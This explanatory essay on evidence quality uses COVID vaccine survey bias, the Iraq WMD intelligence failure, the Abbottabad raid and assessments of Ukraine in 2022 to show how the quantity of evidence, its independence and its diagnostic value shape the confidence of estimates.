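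In the spring of 2021, three surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the answers with official counts of vaccinations.

| Survey | Responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
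| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 a round | 14 percentage points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 a round | 4.2 percentage points |

The usual formula ignores bias, so it gives the Facebook survey a margin of error of only about 0.2 percentage points. The survey's actual error was about 80 times larger. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April its estimate of national uptake was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

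A very small correlation can cause an error this large. The United States has about 255 million adults, and roughly 60 per cent of them had received a dose by then. With 250,000 responses, a ρ of 0.011 produces a 17-point error. The correlation is so small because very few people answer the survey, vaccinated or not. But if this kind of selection caused the whole error, vaccinated people were about twice as likely to respond as unvaccinated people. Collecting another 250,000 responses in the same way would have left the 17-point error unchanged and made the stated margin of error about 30 per cent narrower.

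Meng found a similar problem in a survey about the 2016 presidential election. About 2.3 million responses gave an estimate of Donald Trump's share of the vote that was only as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

The smaller vaccine survey did better because its organisers chose respondents more carefully. Ipsos recruited people by post and gave tablets and internet access to those without them. The Facebook survey reached only Facebook users and did not adjust for education, so its share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 points too low.

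Intelligence files are also a sample of what people might have told the agencies. Suppose 1,000 Iraqis have an opinion about the weapons, and 900 of them think there are none. Collectors record half of those who say there are weapons and 2 per cent of those who say there are not. The files will contain 50 reports that there are weapons and 18 that there are none, so 74 per cent of the reports will support the wrong conclusion. Interviewing twice as many people in the same way would double the number of reports without changing that percentage.

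The comparison is not exact, because Meng assumes that the recorded answers are true, which is not a safe assumption with defectors, and because the existence of a weapon does not depend on what most people think. But collectors did neglect people who might have offered another view of Iraq.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, agree in *Big data, big problems* that it overestimated vaccination, but say they designed it to detect changes and compare places. A biased survey can do both if the bias stays about the same. By early May, its ranking of the states had a correlation of 0.8 with the official ranking. Even in late March, when it ranked the states badly, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match it. Bradley and colleagues reply that the survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it also exaggerated how fast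 vaccination was rising.

The quality of evidence therefore depends on the question it is used to answer. The satellite pictures of Iraqi depots could have shown whether truck traffic was growing if the satellites had photographed the same depots equally often over time, but they did not.

### When more reports cannot correct a mistake

A reader with a fair sample of reports may still reach a wrong conclusion by misreading them. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models people who sometimes mistake evidence against their view for evidence in its favour, and shows that such a person can become almost certain of something false despite receiving an infinite amount of information.

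Suppose Iraq has no weapons, and that 60 of every 100 reports correctly suggest this while 40 suggest the opposite. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of whatever it suggests. After 100 reports, a careful reader who started at even odds ends at more than 3,000 to 1 that there are no weapons, because the true reports outnumber the false ones by 20.

Another reader is already inclined to believe in the weapons. He interprets 3 in 10 of the contrary reports as Iraqi deception and treats them as further evidence of weapons. He therefore counts 58 reports for weapons and 42 against, and his estimated odds that Iraq has weapons rise more than 600-fold. Another hundred such reports would multiply those odds by 600 again.

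If he had ignored the 18 reports he thought deceptive, he would have counted 40 for and 42 against. He would have learned very little, but he would not have become surer of something false. The assessment therefore depends heavily on whether an analyst treats a suspicious denial as worthless or as incriminating.

People can also keep disagreeing forever without misreading anything. If they know how often each kind of evidence appears when a claim is true and when it is false, they should eventually agree. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) prove in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about those frequencies can leave people far apart after unlimited evidence.

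A simplified example shows how this can happen. Two analysts start at even odds that Iraq has weapons. For years they watch Iraq obstruct inspectors who find nothing. Eventually only two explanations remain, both of which had seemed very unlikely. Either Iraq is almost perfect at hiding weapons, or it has none and is risking a war to look armed. One analyst had given perfect concealment a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the dangerous bluff 1 in 10,000. Her colleague had given the same two figures the other way around. She ends up at 10 to 1 that Iraq has weapons, and he ends up at 10 to 1 that it does not.

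More inspections would not have helped analysts tell whether Iraq had hidden its weapons or destroyed them, because inspectors would be expected to find nothing either way. Analysts needed a different kind of evidence. The Iraq Survey Group obtained some after the invasion, when it could search freely for factories and question the people who had destroyed the weapons.

### Was the Iraq evidence abundant?

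Although the agencies had a great many documents about Iraq, the WMD Commission concluded in *Case Study* that "the paucity of intelligence and poor analytical tradecraft" had produced the wrong assessments. It said there was very little human intelligence and virtually no useful signals intelligence (intercepted communications). In 2001 the CIA had only a handful of Iraqi informants on any subject.

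The commission gives several reasons for the shortage. In the late 1990s the agencies concentrated on what Iraq was buying, most of which also had legitimate uses. A study in 2000 recommended that the NSA check whether Iraq was using a particular means of communication for messages about weapons. The NSA did not follow this up vigorously and discovered only in late 2002 that Iraq was using this means of communication, when its staff were already busy with other work. The CIA and the DIA also rewarded their officers largely for how many informants they recruited, which encouraged officers to choose people who were easy to recruit but often knew little of value.

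The largest body of reporting the commission mentions, more than 1,000 reports from technical sensors, contained no definitive sign of weapons work, and analysts hardly used it. The lack of a sign might still have been useful evidence against a weapons programme. Suppose each report had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a real programme. If those chances were independent, 1,000 reports would all miss it with a probability of 37 per cent, and an analyst who had been 90 per cent sure that a programme existed would become 77 per cent sure. But if the sensors could not detect the kind of work Iraq was suspected of, all the reports would miss it for the same reason, and they would not be evidence against a programme. Judging which case is closer to the truth would require knowing more about the sensors.

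Analysts had many reports on Iraq's weapons, but much of the information came from a few sources or fitted more than one explanation, so their error did not come from having too much evidence. The evidence about bin Laden's courier was better in this respect because it came from several separate sources.

More evidence of the right kind would have helped with Iraq, and some of it, such as the specifications of the Medusa rocket, was obtainable. But the commission doubted that even a source in Saddam's inner circle would have convinced analysts that he had destroyed his stocks.

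After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics blamed the agencies for failing to share what they knew. The commission thought the problem over Iraq was different, because most analysts already knew what the others thought and agreed. Circulating the same reports more widely would not have helped much.

### The cases side by side

The Iraq estimate made several claims on different evidence, so the table separates them.

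| | Iraq: nuclear programme | Iraq: biological weapons | Iraq: chemical weapons | Abbottabad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | At least ten CIA papers on the tubes, and reports on other purchases | About 100 from Curveball and one each from three others | Photographs of about 11 suspect depots, and 30 to 40 human sources | At least 25 prisoners on the courier, plus intercepts and months of surveillance |
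| Independent origins | One main purchase and a few weaker signs | Nearly all from one man | Main judgements depended on the same trucks | Several for the courier, few for the man upstairs |
| Diagnostic value | The tubes matched a rocket exactly | Low unless Curveball was honest | Low, since the tankers could also be fire trucks | High for the courier, less for the hidden family, almost none for the walls |
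| Alternatives tested | Rockets, using mistaken advice | Doubts about Curveball, which managers did not resolve | Ordinary munitions, but not fully | Five or six, followed by an outside review |
| Prior | Raised by the surprise of 1991 | High because of past programmes | High because of past use | Low because earlier leads had failed |
| What analysts stated | Moderate confidence | High confidence | High confidence | Likelihoods from 30 to 95 per cent, many near 80 |

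The row for priors may explain why Morell thought the case for Iraqi weapons was much stronger than the case for bin Laden being in the compound. Suppose an analyst starts at 80 per cent that Iraq has weapons, and the new evidence has a combined likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so he ends at 86 per cent. For Abbottabad he starts at 5 per cent and the clues have a combined ratio of 50, so he ends at 72 per cent. He still finds the Iraqi weapons more probable, although the new evidence for them is far weaker. Morell could have been right about which conclusion was more probable at the time and still have overestimated the strength of the intelligence on Iraq.

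This does not excuse the stated confidence of the Iraq estimate. An estimate of 86 per cent that relies mostly on Saddam's past should come with a warning that little recent evidence supports it. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012), which draws on nearly 400 declassified estimates, argues that analysts too often try to eliminate uncertainty when they should describe it. The officials who discussed Abbottabad described their uncertainty better, though they disagreed about how large it was.

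### Objections to comparing them

People write about these two cases because one was a famous failure and the other a famous success. Selecting cases by their outcome can make a relationship look like its opposite. Suppose that 72 of 80 assessments with plenty of good evidence are right, but only 10 of 20 with little evidence are. Good evidence clearly helps in this example, but a writer could choose one of the eight well-supported failures and one of the ten poorly supported successes and conclude that it does harm. The Canadian intelligence unit had plenty of information, and 94 per cent of its forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent. Few people remember the many leads on bin Laden that were thin and wrong.

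The outcome in Iraq also does not prove that the estimate was bad. The Hoover Institution's *Absent Weapons Don't Imply Faulty Intelligence* (2003) made this argument four months after the invasion, when searchers had found no weapons. If the odds that Iraq had weapons were five to one, there was a one in six chance that it had none, so this one failure would be no reason to fault the estimate. Repeated failures on unrelated questions would be a much better reason, because the probability of three failures at those odds is 1 in 216.

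The NIE was wrong about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but all three judgements relied on Iraq's history of deception, and confidence in the biological weapons judgement helped to persuade the chemical weapons analysts. The three errors should therefore count as more than one failure but fewer than three. The case against the estimate is strong mainly because the inquiries found mistakes that analysts could have discovered before the war.

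The comparison is also uneven because the Iraq analysts faced broader questions. The Abbottabad analysts had to decide whether a particular man lived at a particular address, which troops could check in one night. The Iraq analysts had to judge several weapons programmes, including how soon one might produce a bomb, and proving that a country has no hidden weapons is much harder than searching a house.

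A fairer comparison for Abbottabad is the single claim that Iraq had mobile germ plants. That claim was also about specific objects and places, and it depended on Curveball much as the Abbottabad case depended on al-Kuwaiti. But the CIA had checked al-Kuwaiti's identity before the raid, while nobody had verified Curveball's account before the invasion.

The consequences of error also differed. According to the Hoover Institution article, the Bush administration was most worried about assuming that Iraq had no weapons when it did. An official who thinks that mistake is nine times as bad as the opposite one should act at any probability above 10 per cent. He would make the same decision at 60 per cent as at 90, so he would have little reason to ask for a better estimate. A wrong raid on the compound could have killed American troops and damaged relations with Pakistan, so that decision depended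 more on how likely it was that bin Laden was there. Such consequences should not affect the estimate itself, but analysts who had underestimated Iraq in 1991 had their own reasons to fear missing a weapons programme more than reporting one that did not exist.

### Ukraine, 2022

The war in Ukraine allows a comparison that avoids some of these problems, because the same American agencies made two judgements about the same countries at the same time. From late 2021 they warned that Russia was preparing to invade, which it did on 24 February 2022. American officials also expected Russia to overpower Ukraine's forces quickly, and thought Kyiv might fall within days. Ukraine held the city, and Russian troops had withdrawn from the area by early April.

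The agencies had detailed intelligence about Russia's preparations. The main rival explanation was that Vladimir Putin was bluffing to win concessions, and troops near the border were almost as consistent with a bluff as with an invasion. American officials also reported that Russia was moving blood supplies for the wounded towards the border. A government that was only bluffing would have had much less need to do this, so the blood supplies were stronger evidence that Russia planned to invade than another few thousand soldiers would have been.

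The same intelligence was much less useful for predicting how the war would go. Satellite pictures could show how many tanks Russia had assembled, but more pictures would not have shown how well its army would supply them or how hard Ukrainians would fight. General Scott Berrier, who headed the DIA, told senators in March 2022 that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight, and called this "a bad assessment on my part".

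French intelligence made nearly the opposite mistake. That March, General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, said French analysts had expected conquering Ukraine to bring Russia enormous losses, and had thought it would choose another option. They were right about the losses, but Russia invaded anyway. Their conclusion also assumed that Putin judged the losses as they did, and counting Russian troops could not test that either.
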